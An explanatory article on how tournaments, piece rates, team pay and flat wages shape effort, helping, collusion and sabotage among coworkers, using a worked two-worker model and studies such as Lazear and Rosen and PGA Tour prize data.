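# Tournaments, team pay and sabotage: how rewards shape rivalry and cooperation inside organizations and among AI agents

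## What are the ways to reward people who work side by side?

Organizations pay people who do similar work in a few basic ways. A tournament pays by rank, so the best performer gets a larger prize than the others, whatever the margin of victory. A piece rate pays each worker in proportion to her own measured output. Team pay depends on the group's total output, which the members divide among themselves. Flat pay is a wage that does not vary with measured performance. The choice affects how hard people work and whether they help one another, ignore one another or get in one another's way. Economists study these effects in contract theory, which covers how agreements can deal with conflicting interests.

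*Examining Salesperson Effort Allocation in Teams* describes a field experiment at a large department store in China. It covered 29 booths, each with four salespeople working two to a shift. Some booths paid individual commission, and others shared revenue among the staff. Two hypothetical salespeople who share a shift at one of these booths, Lin and Zhao, can illustrate the differences.

On a flat wage, Lin earns the same on an idle day as on a busy one, so she has no financial reason to approach a hesitant customer or to hinder Zhao. With a commission on her own sales (a piece rate), she approaches the customer. But when Zhao's customer asks for a shade that only Lin knows is in the stockroom, Lin doesn't fetch it, because that would take her time and add to Zhao's commission. If the store instead splits a share of the counter's takings between them, Lin gains from every sale, so she fetches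 the shade. However, she also gains from Zhao's sales when she does little herself, and half the reward for each of her own sales goes to Zhao.

Now suppose the store gives a fixed monthly bonus to whichever of the two sells more. Lin sells hard, because each sale improves her chance of getting the bonus. Her chance also improves when Zhao loses a sale, so she may keep quiet about the stockroom, send Zhao's customer to the wrong floor or hide the testers. Or the two may notice that one of them will get the bonus however little they sell, and agree to take it easy and split the money.

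The prize spread is the gap between the winner's reward and the loser's, which here is the bonus. Tournaments are one kind of relative performance evaluation, meaning any scheme that lowers a worker's reward when colleagues do better.

At a real counter, Lin and Zhao share customers, so even a plain commission can tempt Lin to take one of Zhao's. *Compensation and Peer Effects in Competing Sales Teams*, which used department store sales data, reports that the pay system influenced workers' incentives to help peers in the same firm and to compete with them.

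### Why the store does not pay for effort itself

The store wants effort from Lin, meaning demanding work that raises her own output. A wage based on effort would be the best scheme if a manager could observe effort cheaply and reliably, according to *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981), the paper that set out the economic theory of tournaments. But the manager usually sees only Lin's sales, which may be high in a given month because she worked hard or because a tour bus stopped outside.

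The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular account of the work that won Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström that year's economics prize, explains that pay is hard to design when an employee's interests differ from the employer's and the employer cannot observe the employee's behaviour perfectly. A fixed salary would be enough if their interests matched, and the employer could base pay on the behaviour itself if it were perfectly observable. When neither is true, pay has to depend on some measure of results, so it also rewards good luck and penalizes bad luck.

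### Help, sabotage and their neighbours

Fetching the shade for Zhao's customer is help, an act that takes effort and raises a colleague's output. Hiding the testers is sabotage. The usual definition comes from Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989): "any (costly) actions that one worker takes that adversely affect the output of another". *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the economics literature by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), quotes that wording and adds that the saboteur expects a material benefit from the damage. This motive matters because a new pay scheme can only remove the harm that the old one made profitable.

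If Lin hides Zhao's testers to win the bonus, that is sabotage. If she does it to get even because Zhao poached one of her customers last week, it is punishment, which responds to a broken norm or unfairness and often brings the punisher no material gain. If she just enjoys watching Zhao struggle, it is spite, which Chowdhury and Gürtler call "nastiness", and a flat wage would not stop it. Cheating usually inflates the cheater's own score, as when Lin rings up sales that never happened.

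These categories sometimes overlap. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention the claim that the boxer Sonny Liston wore gloves treated with a banned substance that irritated Muhammad Ali's eyes, which would be both cheating and sabotage. They also note that someone with power can bend a norm to present sabotage as punishment, and give the example of the Burmese junta's detention of the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi.

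Withholding information is harder to classify. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of Microsoft, where employees under a ranking-based review system reportedly withheld information so that colleagues would not get ahead of them. Keeping quiet usually takes no effort, so on Lazear's wording it looks more like a refusal to help than like sabotage, even if it hinders the colleague just as much. The distinction matters because an employer can forbid sabotage but has to give people some reason to help.

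Collusion is an agreement among workers, spoken or tacit, that serves them at the expense of whoever set the rewards. Lin and Zhao collude when they take it easy and split the bonus. Lazear and Rosen rule this out by assuming that contestants do not communicate. Free riding means working less because colleagues share the benefit of one's work but not the effort. It is the persistent weakness of team pay, and Lin's slow afternoon is an example.

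### A worked example

A small model makes the comparison between schemes exact. Two workers each choose, once and at the same time, how much effort to put in and how much to help or harm the other. Worker $i$'s output is

$$y_i = e_i + a_j + \text{luck}_i$$

where $e_i$ is her own effort and $a_j$ is what her colleague $j$ does to her: help if it is positive, sabotage if it is negative. Luck is uniform between −1 and 1, meaning that every value in that range is equally likely, and it is independent across the two workers. A unit of output is worth 1. Output can fall below zero, so it is best to read it as measured from some baseline. Each worker bears a cost of

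$$\frac{e^2}{2} + \frac{k a^2}{2}, \qquad k = 4.$$

Squaring means that the first bit of effort or help costs almost nothing, each further bit costs more than the last, and sabotage costs the saboteur as much as the same amount of help would. Setting $k = 4$ makes help four times as costly as the same amount of effort. Danilov, Irlenbusch and Harbring (2019), in *Helping under a Combination of Team and Tournament Incentives*, use nearly the same model with three workers. They also make help costlier than effort, by a third, because a helper often has to learn the colleague's task first. The workers are risk-neutral, meaning they care about their average pay minus their costs, not about swings in income.

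Luck this large can hide whether an employee made an effort. Suppose Lin's output is 0.8 and Zhao has neither helped nor hindered her. She may have put in an effort of 1 and had slightly bad luck (−0.2), or put in no effort and had very good luck (0.8). Because luck is uniform, both cases are equally likely to produce 0.8, or any other output between 0 and 1. The store therefore learns nothing from an output in this range about which effort Lin chose.

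One formula can hold all four pay schemes. Drago and Garvey (1993), in *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, wrote it down for two workers who can each work and help. In slightly changed notation, worker 1 receives

$$w + pP + r y_1 + g(y_1 + y_2)$$

where $w$ is a flat wage, $p$ is a prize for finishing first, $P$ is the probability of finishing first, $r$ is a piece rate and $g$ is a share of total output. Setting all but one of these to zero gives a pure scheme (in practice a small fixed wage usually goes with the others). An extra unit of her own output brings worker 1 the amount $r + g$, plus the prize times the rise in her chance of winning. An extra unit of her colleague's output brings her only $g$, minus the prize times the fall in her chance. The piece rate drops out of the second sum altogether. Only the share gives her a reason to help, and only the prize gives her a reason to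 harm.

**The best possible outcome.** Surplus is expected output minus the cost of effort and of help or sabotage, counted per worker. If both workers behave alike, each produces $e + a$ on average, so

$$\text{surplus} = e + a - \frac{e^2}{2} - 2a^2.$$

An extra unit of effort or help adds 1 to output. The marginal cost is $e$ for effort and $4a$ for help, so surplus is highest when $e = 1$ and $a = 0.25$. Subtracting the costs of effort (0.5) and help (0.125) from the output of 1.25 leaves a surplus of 0.625, the most that any pay scheme for these two workers can produce.

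Under a **piece rate** of $r$, a worker raises her effort until its marginal cost equals $r$, so $e = r$. Lazear and Rosen show that firms competing for workers bid the rate up to the full value of the output, which here is 1. Effort is therefore 1, the best level. Helping or sabotaging a coworker has a cost and earns her nothing, so she does neither, and $a = 0$. The surplus is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. At half that rate, effort would be 0.5 and the surplus 0.375.

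The piece rate is efficient in Lazear and Rosen's model because workers there cannot affect one another's output. When workers can help one another, the piece rate yields 0.125 less surplus per worker than the maximum, a loss of one fifth.

**Flat pay.** With a fixed wage, a worker earns the same whatever their effort, help or sabotage. All three are a burden to the worker, so $e = 0$, $a = 0$ and the surplus is 0. This understates how much salaried people work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes Holmström's finding that people whose current salary does not depend on performance may still work hard to raise their future salary. The zero is better read as the work that the wage adds to what other motives supply. Flat pay also has an advantage that the surplus figure leaves out. When parts of a job are hard to measure, a fixed salary does not draw effort towards the measurable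 parts, such as a teacher's work on pupils' test scores rather than their creativity.

All of this assumes that people care only about their own pay and costs. In the model, Lin's effort under a piece rate is 1 whoever works next to her. But *Examining Salesperson Effort Allocation in Teams* reports that under individual commission in the Chinese department store, the weaker salesperson worked less as the colleague's ability rose, and the stronger one worked less as the colleague's ability fell. The study attributes this to social preferences, meaning that salespeople care about others' outcomes as well as their own. The model's figures are therefore a benchmark for the effect of pay alone, and real workers will depart from them.

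### Where the piece rate falls short

A surplus of 0.5 out of 0.625 is good, so why would anyone use a scheme that encourages sabotage or free riding instead?

Part of the answer is the missing help. If anything, the worked example understates this problem, because it assumes that a worker's effort on her own task doesn't make helping harder. When the two compete for the same hours, as Drago and Garvey allow, a higher piece rate draws more of her time to her own task and reduces help further. The evidence for this is weak. The published version of *Incentives for Helping on the Job* (Drago and Garvey, 1998) tested the model on reports from Australian work groups. It found that strong promotion incentives went with less helping, while piece rates and profit-sharing appeared to have little effect on it. The piece-rate result fits the worked example, where help is zero under both a piece rate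 and flat pay, but the profit-sharing result doesn't, because a share of the total should encourage help. The pay measures were crude, though, since the working paper measured how many people in a group were on each scheme and not how much money depended on it.

An employer can pay workers for helping each other if it can see the help, and supervisors can sometimes see at least some of it. Drago and Garvey cite William Whyte's 1956 study of a competitive management training programme at General Electric, where trainees had to cooperate better than their rivals to come out ahead. But help shows up in the figures of the colleague who receives it, so someone has to notice who gave it before the employer can reward them.

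Another difficulty is common shocks, meaning luck that affects all workers alike, such as the weather or a holiday crowd. If a festival adds 0.5 to both Lin's and Zhao's output, a piece rate pays each of them 0.5 more for luck, and a slow month takes it away again. The risk-neutral workers in the example would not mind this and would still choose $e = 1$. Most employees do mind, and an employer can usually bear the risk more easily than they can. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concludes from Holmström's work that pay should depend less on noisier measures and that, where others face the same shocks, comparing a worker with them is better than using her own result alone. The festival adds the same amount to both workers' output, so the difference between them doesn't change. This is the main case for relative performance evaluation among workers who dislike risk.

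Employers often cannot measure what each worker produces. Lazear and Rosen observe that salespeople typically work on piece rates because their sales are easy to count, whereas an executive's effect on company profits is too expensive to measure for every candidate. Danilov and colleagues describe the same problem in software and product development, where teams of about three to nine people deliver a working prototype every few weeks. The company can see what the prototype earns but not how much each member contributed, and at best it can get a relative judgement from colleagues about who did most. An employer without a usable figure for each worker may still know who did better, which is enough to run a tournament, or what the group produced together, which is enough for team pay.

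## How does a tournament make people work harder?

A bonus for whoever sells more gives both Lin and Zhao a reason to work, and Lazear and Rosen calculated how much effort it produces. Their argument is easiest to follow if we leave help and sabotage out of the worked example, so that a worker's output is her effort plus her luck. They also assume that Lin and Zhao haven't agreed to put in less effort.

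### From the prize to the effort

Call the winner's prize $W_1$ and the loser's $W_2$. Lin wins if her output is the higher one:

$$e_L + \text{luck}_L > e_Z + \text{luck}_Z, \quad\text{or}\quad e_L - e_Z > \text{luck}_Z - \text{luck}_L.$$

In words, her lead in effort has to be larger than Zhao's lead in luck. Let $G(x)$ be the probability that Zhao's lead in luck is smaller than $x$. Lin's chance of winning is then $G(e_L - e_Z)$, and her expected pay minus her cost is

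$$W_2 + (W_1 - W_2)\,G(e_L - e_Z) - \frac{e_L^2}{2}.$$

She gets the loser's prize whatever happens, and the prize spread on top of it if she wins.

A little more effort changes the result only when the contest would otherwise have been nearly tied. The density $g$ of the difference in luck measures how common such near-ties are, so an extra unit of effort raises Lin's chance of winning at the rate $g(e_L - e_Z)$. She keeps adding effort until its marginal cost, $e_L$, equals the spread times that density. Zhao does the same calculation. Because the density is symmetric around zero, both arrive at the same effort, the gap between them is zero, and

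$$e = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0).$$

When two evenly matched contestants work equally hard, each wins half the time and the winner is decided only by luck. Both still have to work, because whoever eased off would win less often.

In the example, each worker's luck is uniform between −1 and 1. The difference between two such draws ranges from −2 to 2, and its density is a triangle that peaks at zero. The triangle has a base of 4 and an area of 1, so its height is $g(0) = 0.5$. If Lin puts in 0.1 more effort than Zhao, her chance of winning rises from 50% to about 55%.

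A spread of 2 therefore gives $e = 1$, the best level of effort. Together the two workers produce 2 on average, so a store that just breaks even can pay the winner 2 and the loser nothing. Each worker expects to earn 1 at an effort cost of 0.5, which leaves a surplus of 0.5, the same as under the piece rate. This equivalence is Lazear and Rosen's main result for risk-neutral workers.

### The spread drives effort and the level drives entry

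In the formula, effort depends only on the difference between the prizes, so prizes of 12 and 10 produce the same effort as prizes of 2 and 0. But people will take part only if the average prize covers the cost of that effort. With prizes of 1 and −1, Lin would expect to earn nothing for work that costs her 0.5, so she wouldn't take part.

A wider spread always increases effort here, but it can reduce the surplus. A spread of 3 raises effort to 1.5 and its cost to 1.125, which lowers the surplus to 0.375. Lazear and Rosen argue that competition among employers keeps spreads from getting this wide. A rival could attract the workers with a narrower spread, because the cost of their effort would fall by more than their output.

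They use the same logic to explain executive pay. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, although their skills do not triple that day. They argue that the president's salary is a prize that motivates the people still competing for it. This could explain high pay at the top, but it doesn't prove that firms set pay for this reason. Clemson University's *Rank Order Tournaments*, a set of teaching notes on the model, distinguishes tournaments from the "superstar" effect, in which the most talented people end up in the biggest places.

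### Too much luck and too little

Suppose luck is twice as large, uniform between −2 and 2. Near-ties become rarer, $g(0)$ falls to 0.25, and a spread of 2 now produces an effort of only 0.5. The store needs a spread of 4 to bring effort back to 1. Lazear and Rosen explain that when luck matters more, a given amount of effort raises the chance of winning by less, so the stakes have to rise. If luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $g(0) = 1/(2\sigma\sqrt{\pi})$, and the required spread grows in proportion to $\sigma$.

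In the model, however much luck grows, the employer can keep effort unchanged by widening the spread between the prizes. One question in the Clemson University notes is how that can still be true as luck grows without limit. The worked example suggests a practical limit, because the average prize still has to equal the average output of 1, so a spread of 4 means paying the winner 3 and charging the loser 1. Lazear and Rosen describe this part of the prizes as an entrance fee that each contestant stakes and the winner collects. Few employees could put up a large stake, and many would refuse, so a real employer will eventually be unable to widen the spread any further.

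Very little luck causes a different problem. If luck is uniform between −0.25 and 0.25, the formula gives a spread of 0.5 for an effort of 1. But if both workers put in 1, Lin's even chance of winning would be worth 0.25 to her and her effort would cost 0.5. She would be better off doing nothing and taking the loser's prize.

If Lin does nothing, though, Zhao's best reply is an effort of only a third. Lin would then want to overtake Zhao with 0.56, Zhao's best reply to that is 0.70, and Lin's is 0.80. Zhao then does best to give up, and the cycle repeats. Whatever efforts they choose, at least one of them could do better by changing, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies, in which each contestant settles on a definite effort instead of choosing at random. The store could restore stability with a narrower prize spread, but in this example it would then get an effort of 0.5 at most.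 Lazear and Rosen conclude that contests are feasible only when chance plays a significant part. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, note that a stable outcome may also fail to exist when there are many contestants.

With more than two contestants, the employer must also decide which ranks to reward, and the best choice depends on how luck is distributed as well as how large it is. Drugov and Ryvkin study identical, risk-neutral contestants and a fixed prize budget. When extreme luck is rare, giving the whole budget to the winner produces the most effort. But in some fields, such as the sale of creative products, a few people have enormous luck and finish far ahead. A bit more effort then seldom changes who comes first, though it can still change the lower ranks, so sharing the prizes produces more effort. If luck follows a power law, the best scheme rewards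 everyone except the person in last place.

### Why pay by rank at all?

So far the tournament has only matched the piece rate, and only with carefully chosen prizes. One reason to use it anyway is that a manager can often rank people whose output is too costly to measure.

Lazear and Rosen show that a bonus for beating a fixed standard can produce the same effort as a prize for beating a competitor. Lin's result also depends less on luck, because only her own luck counts, not a competitor's. But the store has to measure her output to compare it with the standard, and if she misses it, the store can't tell whether she did too little or the whole shop had a bad month.

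Common shocks like this are the other reason to pay by rank. Suppose a good season adds 1 to both workers' output, a bad season subtracts 1, and the two are equally likely. Under a piece rate of 1, this raises the variance of Lin's pay from 1/3 to 4/3. In the tournament she gets 2 or 0 with equal probability in either season, so the variance is 1. Her average pay and her effort are the same under both schemes. If she dislikes risk and variance is a fair measure of it, she should prefer the tournament when output varies with the season and the piece rate when it doesn't.

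Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, proved a general version of this. A risk-neutral employer hires identical workers who dislike risk, and sees only each worker's output. The paper compares the best tournament with the best set of individual contracts, in which each worker's pay depends only on her own output.

Without a common shock, an individual contract is better for the employer than a tournament. The proof replaces any tournament with an individual contract under which each level of output brings a worker the same satisfaction it would have brought on average in the tournament. Workers then have the same reason to work as before, but their pay no longer depends on their rivals' luck. Because workers dislike risk, the employer can give them the same satisfaction for less money.

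A tournament works better than individual contracts if the common shock varies widely enough. Output is then such a poor guide to effort that the best individual contract offers no incentives, while the ranking is unaffected. Tournaments also do well in large groups, where a worker's rank becomes a very accurate guide to her output without the common shock. With enough workers, an employer who can't see the shock does nearly as well with a tournament as one who can see it. The employer also doesn't need to know how large such shocks tend to be, because the best tournament is the same in every case.

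The first of these results differs from Lazear and Rosen's numerical examples, in which risk-averse workers prefer a tournament even without common shocks, because the two papers compare the tournament with different contracts. Lazear and Rosen use a simple piece rate with a guaranteed minimum, while Green and Stokey use the best contract of any form. In one of Lazear and Rosen's examples, workers with ample other income prefer the tournament as long as luck plays a small enough part.

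*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) draws the general lesson that comparing workers is valuable only for the information it yields, and that "competition per se is worthless." Zhao's sales help the store judge how much of Lin's result was due to the season. If the season had no effect, the store would learn nothing about Lin from Zhao's sales.

An employer can usually make better use of this information than by ranking workers. Green and Stokey report another of Holmström's results, that under certain kinds of common shock the employer can base pay on just a worker's own output and the group's average without losing useful information. A store with accurate sales figures could therefore adjust Lin's commission for how the whole floor did that month. A pure tournament makes the most sense when common shocks are large and the employer can rank workers but can't measure their output.

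### Unequal contestants

Suppose Lin and Zhao are no longer equally able. Zhao knows the regular customers, and so sells 0.5 more than Lin for the same effort. Near-ties are now less common, because Lin needs about 0.5 more luck than Zhao to draw level. The density at that point is 0.375, and with a spread of 2 both workers cut their effort to 0.75, because extra effort is less likely to change who wins. With a head start of 1, both drop to 0.5. With a head start of 2, which is the most that luck can make up, neither has any reason to work.

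*Do Tournaments Have Incentive Effects?*, a 1988 working paper by Ehrenberg and Bognanno, describes three kinds of inequality between contestants: one may have a head start, produce more with the same effort, or find effort less costly. Suppose each level of effort costs Zhao twice as much as it costs Lin. With a spread of 2, Lin chooses an effort of 0.8 and Zhao chooses 0.4. The best levels would be 1 and 0.5, so both fall short by a fifth. In all three cases, a wider spread still raises effort.

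Real contests can be very lopsided. Slate reported that in PGA Tour golf events between 1999 and 2006, players with automatic entry averaged 3 to 6 strokes under par, while Tiger Woods averaged 10 to 14. Against a rival that strong, most players have little reason to try harder for first prize, although they can also win money for lower places.

An employer who knows which worker is stronger can use a handicap. In the example where effort costs Zhao twice as much, the store could add 0.5, the gap between their best levels of output, to Zhao's sales before comparing them with Lin's. This makes the contest close again, and a spread of 2 leads each of them to return to their best level of effort.

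Lazear and Rosen found, however, that employers competing for workers would give only half this handicap. With the full handicap, Lin would be better off in a contest against someone as able as herself, because she would no longer benefit from adding more to joint output than Zhao. With half the handicap, both types are willing to enter the same contest. The store then has to widen the spread slightly, to about 2.3, to keep effort at the right level.

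None of this works if the employer can't tell strong workers from weaker ones. Lazear and Rosen show that weaker workers would want to enter the strong workers' contests because the prizes are higher, even though they would be less likely to win. A gap between the winning and losing prizes wide enough to deter them would also make the strong workers work too hard. Employers therefore rely on credentials and past results to decide who competes with whom.

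### Do people respond as the theory predicts?

Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987), in *Tournaments and Piece Rates*, ran the first well-known laboratory test. Preuß, Schweda and Worch's presentation of the study describes ten experiments with 225 students from economics courses at New York University. Nine experiments lasted 12 rounds and one lasted 25. The students chose an effort number from 0 to 100 rather than doing actual work, and the cost of that effort came out of their earnings. The experimenters added a random number to each choice, and in the tournaments the higher total won the larger prize. The random numbers were uniformly distributed, as in the worked example, so the predicted effort follows the same formula.

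When contestants were equal, average effort was close to the prediction and about the same in a tournament as under a piece rate designed to produce the same effort. But individual choices varied much more in tournaments, and the variance of effort in each one was more than three times that under the piece rate. Preuß and colleagues suggest that choosing how hard to work is more difficult in a tournament because the best choice depends on what the opponent will do. Giving the students more information didn't make their choices significantly more uniform.

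When the contestants were unequal, the theory predicted that the disadvantaged student would put in half as much effort as the opponent, but disadvantaged students put in much more than that. Facing a stronger rival therefore discouraged them less than predicted. It is unclear how far this result applies to jobs, where the effort is real and the contest lasts for years instead of 12 quick rounds.

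The experiment also mainly tested whether effort would settle at the predicted level, which is not quite the same as testing whether a larger prize makes people try harder. Ehrenberg and Bognanno (1990) studied the second question in *Do Tournaments Have Incentive Effects?*, using 39 events from the 1984 men's PGA Tour. The events divided their prize money by rank in nearly the same way, with 18% for the winner and 10.8% for second place, but the total ranged from about $200,000 to $800,000. Each additional $100,000 in total prize money therefore widened the gap between first and second place by $7,200, and the gaps between lower ranks also grew.

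After adjusting for the course, the weather, the player's ability and the quality of the field, the study found that an extra $100,000 in prize money was associated with scores 1.1 strokes lower per player over the four rounds. This supports the theory, but the estimate is somewhat fragile. Players in the same event share conditions that the adjustments may miss, so their scores are not fully independent evidence. When Ehrenberg and Bognanno used one average per event, the effect was the same size but only borderline significant. With another correction for the same problem, the effect was significant only for players who already had automatic entry to the next season's events. The other players were also competing for that entry, so one event's prize money is a poorer measure of what they stood to gain.

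The prize money had almost no effect on scores in the first two rounds. This could count against the theory, since a good shot on the first day lowers the final score as much as one on the last. But it would also make sense if effort in golf means keeping up concentration when tired, as the 1988 working paper suggested. Professionals may play well on the first day, before they are tired, whatever the prize is.

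The final round allows a sharper test because players in the same event then have different amounts to gain. Moving from third to second place was worth 4% of the total prize money, while moving from twenty-third to twenty-second was worth 0.1%. Ehrenberg and Bognanno studied the 1987 European golf tour in *The Incentive Effects of Tournaments Revisited* (1990) and found that players did better when they had more to gain from effort in the final round, and also when the total prize money was higher. The final-round comparison isn't perfect either, because players near the lead also differ from those further back in other ways.

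The laboratory and golf results make it fairly likely that people respond to prize spreads, though individuals vary a lot. But the students could choose only their own number, and a golfer can do little to another player's ball. Salespeople who share a counter can also win by undermining each other's sales.

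## Why does a tournament make sabotage worthwhile?

The bonus depends only on the gap between Lin's sales and Zhao's. Lin can widen it equally by making a sale or by making Zhao lose one, but only the first helps the store. Chowdhury and Gürtler credit Dye (1984) and Lazear (1989) with the first models in which contestants can both improve their own results and sabotage their rivals'. According to Münster's *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (2006), Nalebuff and Stiglitz had already pointed out the temptation to sabotage in 1983.

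### One prize, two ways to win it

To put sabotage back into the worked example, let $s_L$ be the amount by which Lin lowers Zhao's output, and $s_Z$ the amount by which Zhao lowers hers. (Sabotage is negative help, so $s = -a$.) Before luck comes into it, Lin's lead is

$$(e_L - s_Z) - (e_Z - s_L) = e_L + s_L - e_Z - s_Z.$$

Her effort and her sabotage enter this sum with the same sign and the same weight. Her expected pay minus her costs is

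$$W_2 + (W_1 - W_2)\,G(e_L + s_L - e_Z - s_Z) - \frac{e_L^2}{2} - \frac{k s_L^2}{2}.$$

An extra unit of either one raises her chance of winning at the same rate, so the reasoning that gave the formula for effort now applies to sabotage too:

$$e = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0), \qquad k s = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0).$$

The right-hand sides are identical, so an employer who widens the spread to get more effort also gets more sabotage. With $k = 4$, sabotage is a quarter of effort at every spread.

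A spread of 2 still gives $e = 1$, but it now also gives $s = 0.25$, or $a = -0.25$. Each worker's average output is 0.75, her effort costs her 0.5 and her sabotage costs her 0.125. The surplus is 0.125, compared with 0.5 when sabotage was impossible. Two thirds of the loss is destroyed output, and the rest is the workers' cost of sabotage.

If only Lin committed sabotage, reducing Zhao's output by 0.25, her chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 62%. With a prize spread of 2, that increase is worth 0.23 to her, nearly twice the cost of the sabotage. But Zhao can do the same, and when both do, each one's chance returns to 50%. Both would be better off if neither did it, but neither gains by being the only one to stop.

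Making the outcome depend more on luck doesn't help, because it reduces effort as well as sabotage, and if the store then widens the spread to restore effort, the sabotage comes back too. A handicap that evens up a contest also strengthens the reason to sabotage along with the reason to work.

Sabotage is a pure loss here because effort is useful. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that sabotage can do some good when effort isn't useful. For example, if employees compete for a promotion by pestering or bribing the boss, the prospect of sabotage by their colleagues may discourage them.

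### The case for a smaller prize

What spread should the store choose, knowing this? Write $m$ for the spread times $g(0)$, so that $e = m$ and $s = m/k$. The surplus per worker is then

$$m\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) - \frac{m^2}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right),$$

and it is highest when

$$m = \frac{k-1}{k+1}.$$

For $k = 4$ this is 0.6. Because $g(0)$ is 0.5, the best spread is 1.2, which gives $e = 0.6$, $a = -0.15$ and a surplus of 0.225.

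The narrower spread lowers output per worker from 0.75 to 0.45, but it lowers the workers' costs by more, from 0.625 to 0.225. This lets the store pay them less, since it has to pay only enough to make the job worth taking. A manager who looked only at sales would miss this saving and think the narrower spread was a mistake.

The best spread depends heavily on how hard sabotage is:

| Cost of sabotage relative to effort ($k$) | Best spread | Effort | Sabotage | Surplus at the best spread | Surplus at a spread of 2 |
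|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.08 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Sabotage impossible | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When sabotage takes the same effort as work, each worker destroys a unit of output for every unit the other adds, and the employer does best without a tournament. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that Drago and Turnbull also recommended in 1991 that, where sabotage is a serious threat, the employer should set the spread to zero and motivate people another way. The last column shows the result if the employer ignores the problem and keeps the spread at 2, which is worse than a flat wage whenever $k$ is below 3.

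Lazear argued that when rewards depend on comparisons between workers, smaller differences in pay reduce uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm. He concluded that some pay compression, meaning smaller differences than workers' results alone would suggest, is efficient among the workers being compared. The argument gives no reason to compress pay between people who aren't competing. Personnel managers often defend compressed pay as a way to keep the peace, but Lazear found this far from obvious, because better workers may resent earning little more than everyone else.

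Even the best tournament in the example produces less than half the surplus of 0.5 that a piece rate produces. The advantages of ranking, such as cancelling out common shocks, would have to be large to make up the difference.

### Does sabotage always grow with the prize?

In the worked example, effort and sabotage have separate costs, and both effort and sabotage rise in proportion to the spread. *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (Chen, 2003) instead assumes that contestants divide their energy between work and attacks on one another. Under certain conditions, the amount of sabotage in that model doesn't depend on the spread.

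According to Münster's comparison of the two models, Chen assumes that an hour of sabotage is as tiring as an hour of work, so only the total matters. Each hour of work adds the same amount to output, while each further attack on the same victim does less damage than the last. Lin therefore sabotages Zhao until extra time spent on sabotage would reduce Zhao's output by no more than the same time spent working would add to her own. The size of the bonus doesn't affect that comparison. If an hour of work produces 1 unit and $s$ hours of sabotage destroy $\sqrt{s}$ units, she stops sabotaging after a quarter of an hour. Once the bonus is large enough to make her put in more than a quarter of an hour in total, raising it further increases only her work.

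Under those conditions, a narrower spread would reduce effort at the store without reducing sabotage. But the conditions are unusual. Chowdhury and Gürtler call the assumptions very restrictive, and Amegashie's *Sabotage in Contests: An Overview* (2013) traces the result to a linearity assumption. If the hundredth hour of work were less productive than the first, a bigger bonus would again lead to more sabotage.

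Amegashie also describes his own model, which goes to the other extreme. Contestants can first make their rivals' work more difficult and then compete. Up to a certain prize, they work without sabotaging each other. Above it, a larger prize increases sabotage but not effort, so an employer would gain nothing by offering more. The models differ on how fast sabotage grows with the prize, and an employer would need to know something about the particular job to tell which fits best.

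### Keeping quiet is enough

A contestant can sabotage a rival just by deliberately staying silent or being less willing to help. Münster uses "sabotage" for everything from these to physical damage, because they all improve a contestant's chances in the same way.

Suppose Lin could add 0.25 to Zhao's output, with no effort, by telling Zhao something about the stockroom. Under a piece rate, this doesn't reduce her pay, so even slight goodwill is enough reason to speak up. In a tournament with a spread of 2, it lowers her chance of winning from 50% to about 38%, which costs her 0.23 in expected pay. She can therefore like Zhao and still have a good reason to say nothing.

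The cost of sabotage limits how much damage Lin does deliberately, but it doesn't discourage silence, which has no such cost. A smaller spread does help, because for small amounts, each unit of output she gives Zhao lowers her expected prize by the spread times $g(0)$. That loss is 1 at a spread of 2 and 0.6 at a spread of 1.2. If she cares enough about Zhao or the customer to value a unit of Zhao's output at 0.8, she speaks up at the narrower spread but not at the wider one.

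### Why rivals attack the ablest

A third contestant gives a saboteur a choice of victim. Suppose another salesperson, Mei, sells as much as Lin on average, while Zhao averages 0.5 more than either. The bonus goes to the best of the three, and luck works as before. Lin wins about 21% of the time. If she takes 0.1 off Zhao's output, her chance of winning rises by 2.4 percentage points. Taking 0.1 off Mei's output raises it by only 1.3 points.

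This is because Lin gains nothing from beating one rival unless she also beats the other. She is more likely to be ahead of Mei than of Zhao, so Zhao is more often the only person keeping her from the bonus. Münster proves that this holds for three or more contestants and for most of the luck distributions economists commonly use. Chen likewise finds that abler members of an organization suffer more attacks. An attack on Zhao also helps Mei, who does nothing, so sabotage tends to become less attractive as the number of contestants grows.

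Münster suggests that this may help explain why, in some studies of workplace bullying, the victims were more punctual, accurate and achievement-oriented than their colleagues. Psychologists often attribute the pattern to group norms, but such people are also the most dangerous rivals for a promotion. Münster's explanation is plausible, though the studies he cites don't test it against the group-norms explanation.

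Contestants can attract sabotage for reasons other than ability. In other studies, the victims were unassertive or poor at handling conflict. Münster explains these findings with a version of the model in which some contestants are easier to harm. New employees, for example, depend on colleagues for basic information about the job, so rivals can set them back just by withholding it. New employees win less often as a result.

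### Who wins, and who bothers to enter

Employers also use tournaments to find out whom to promote, and sabotage aimed at the ablest contestants interferes with that. Münster analyzes contests in which a contestant's costs depend only on her total sabotage, however she divides it among her rivals. Suppose that everyone sabotages everyone else and that Zhao still has a better chance of winning than Mei. Lin could then improve her own chance, at no extra cost, by moving a little of her sabotage from Mei to Zhao. She would keep doing so until Zhao and Mei were equally likely to win. Since all the contestants reason this way, they end up with the same chance of promotion, however able they are.

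Contestants can have equal chances of winning even when their abilities differ considerably. In an example with two able contestants and one weaker one, all three can be equally likely to win even if effort and sabotage cost the weaker one two and a half times as much. With one able contestant and two weaker ones, the limit is 1.6 times. Above that limit, the weaker two sabotage the able one, but she remains the most likely to win.

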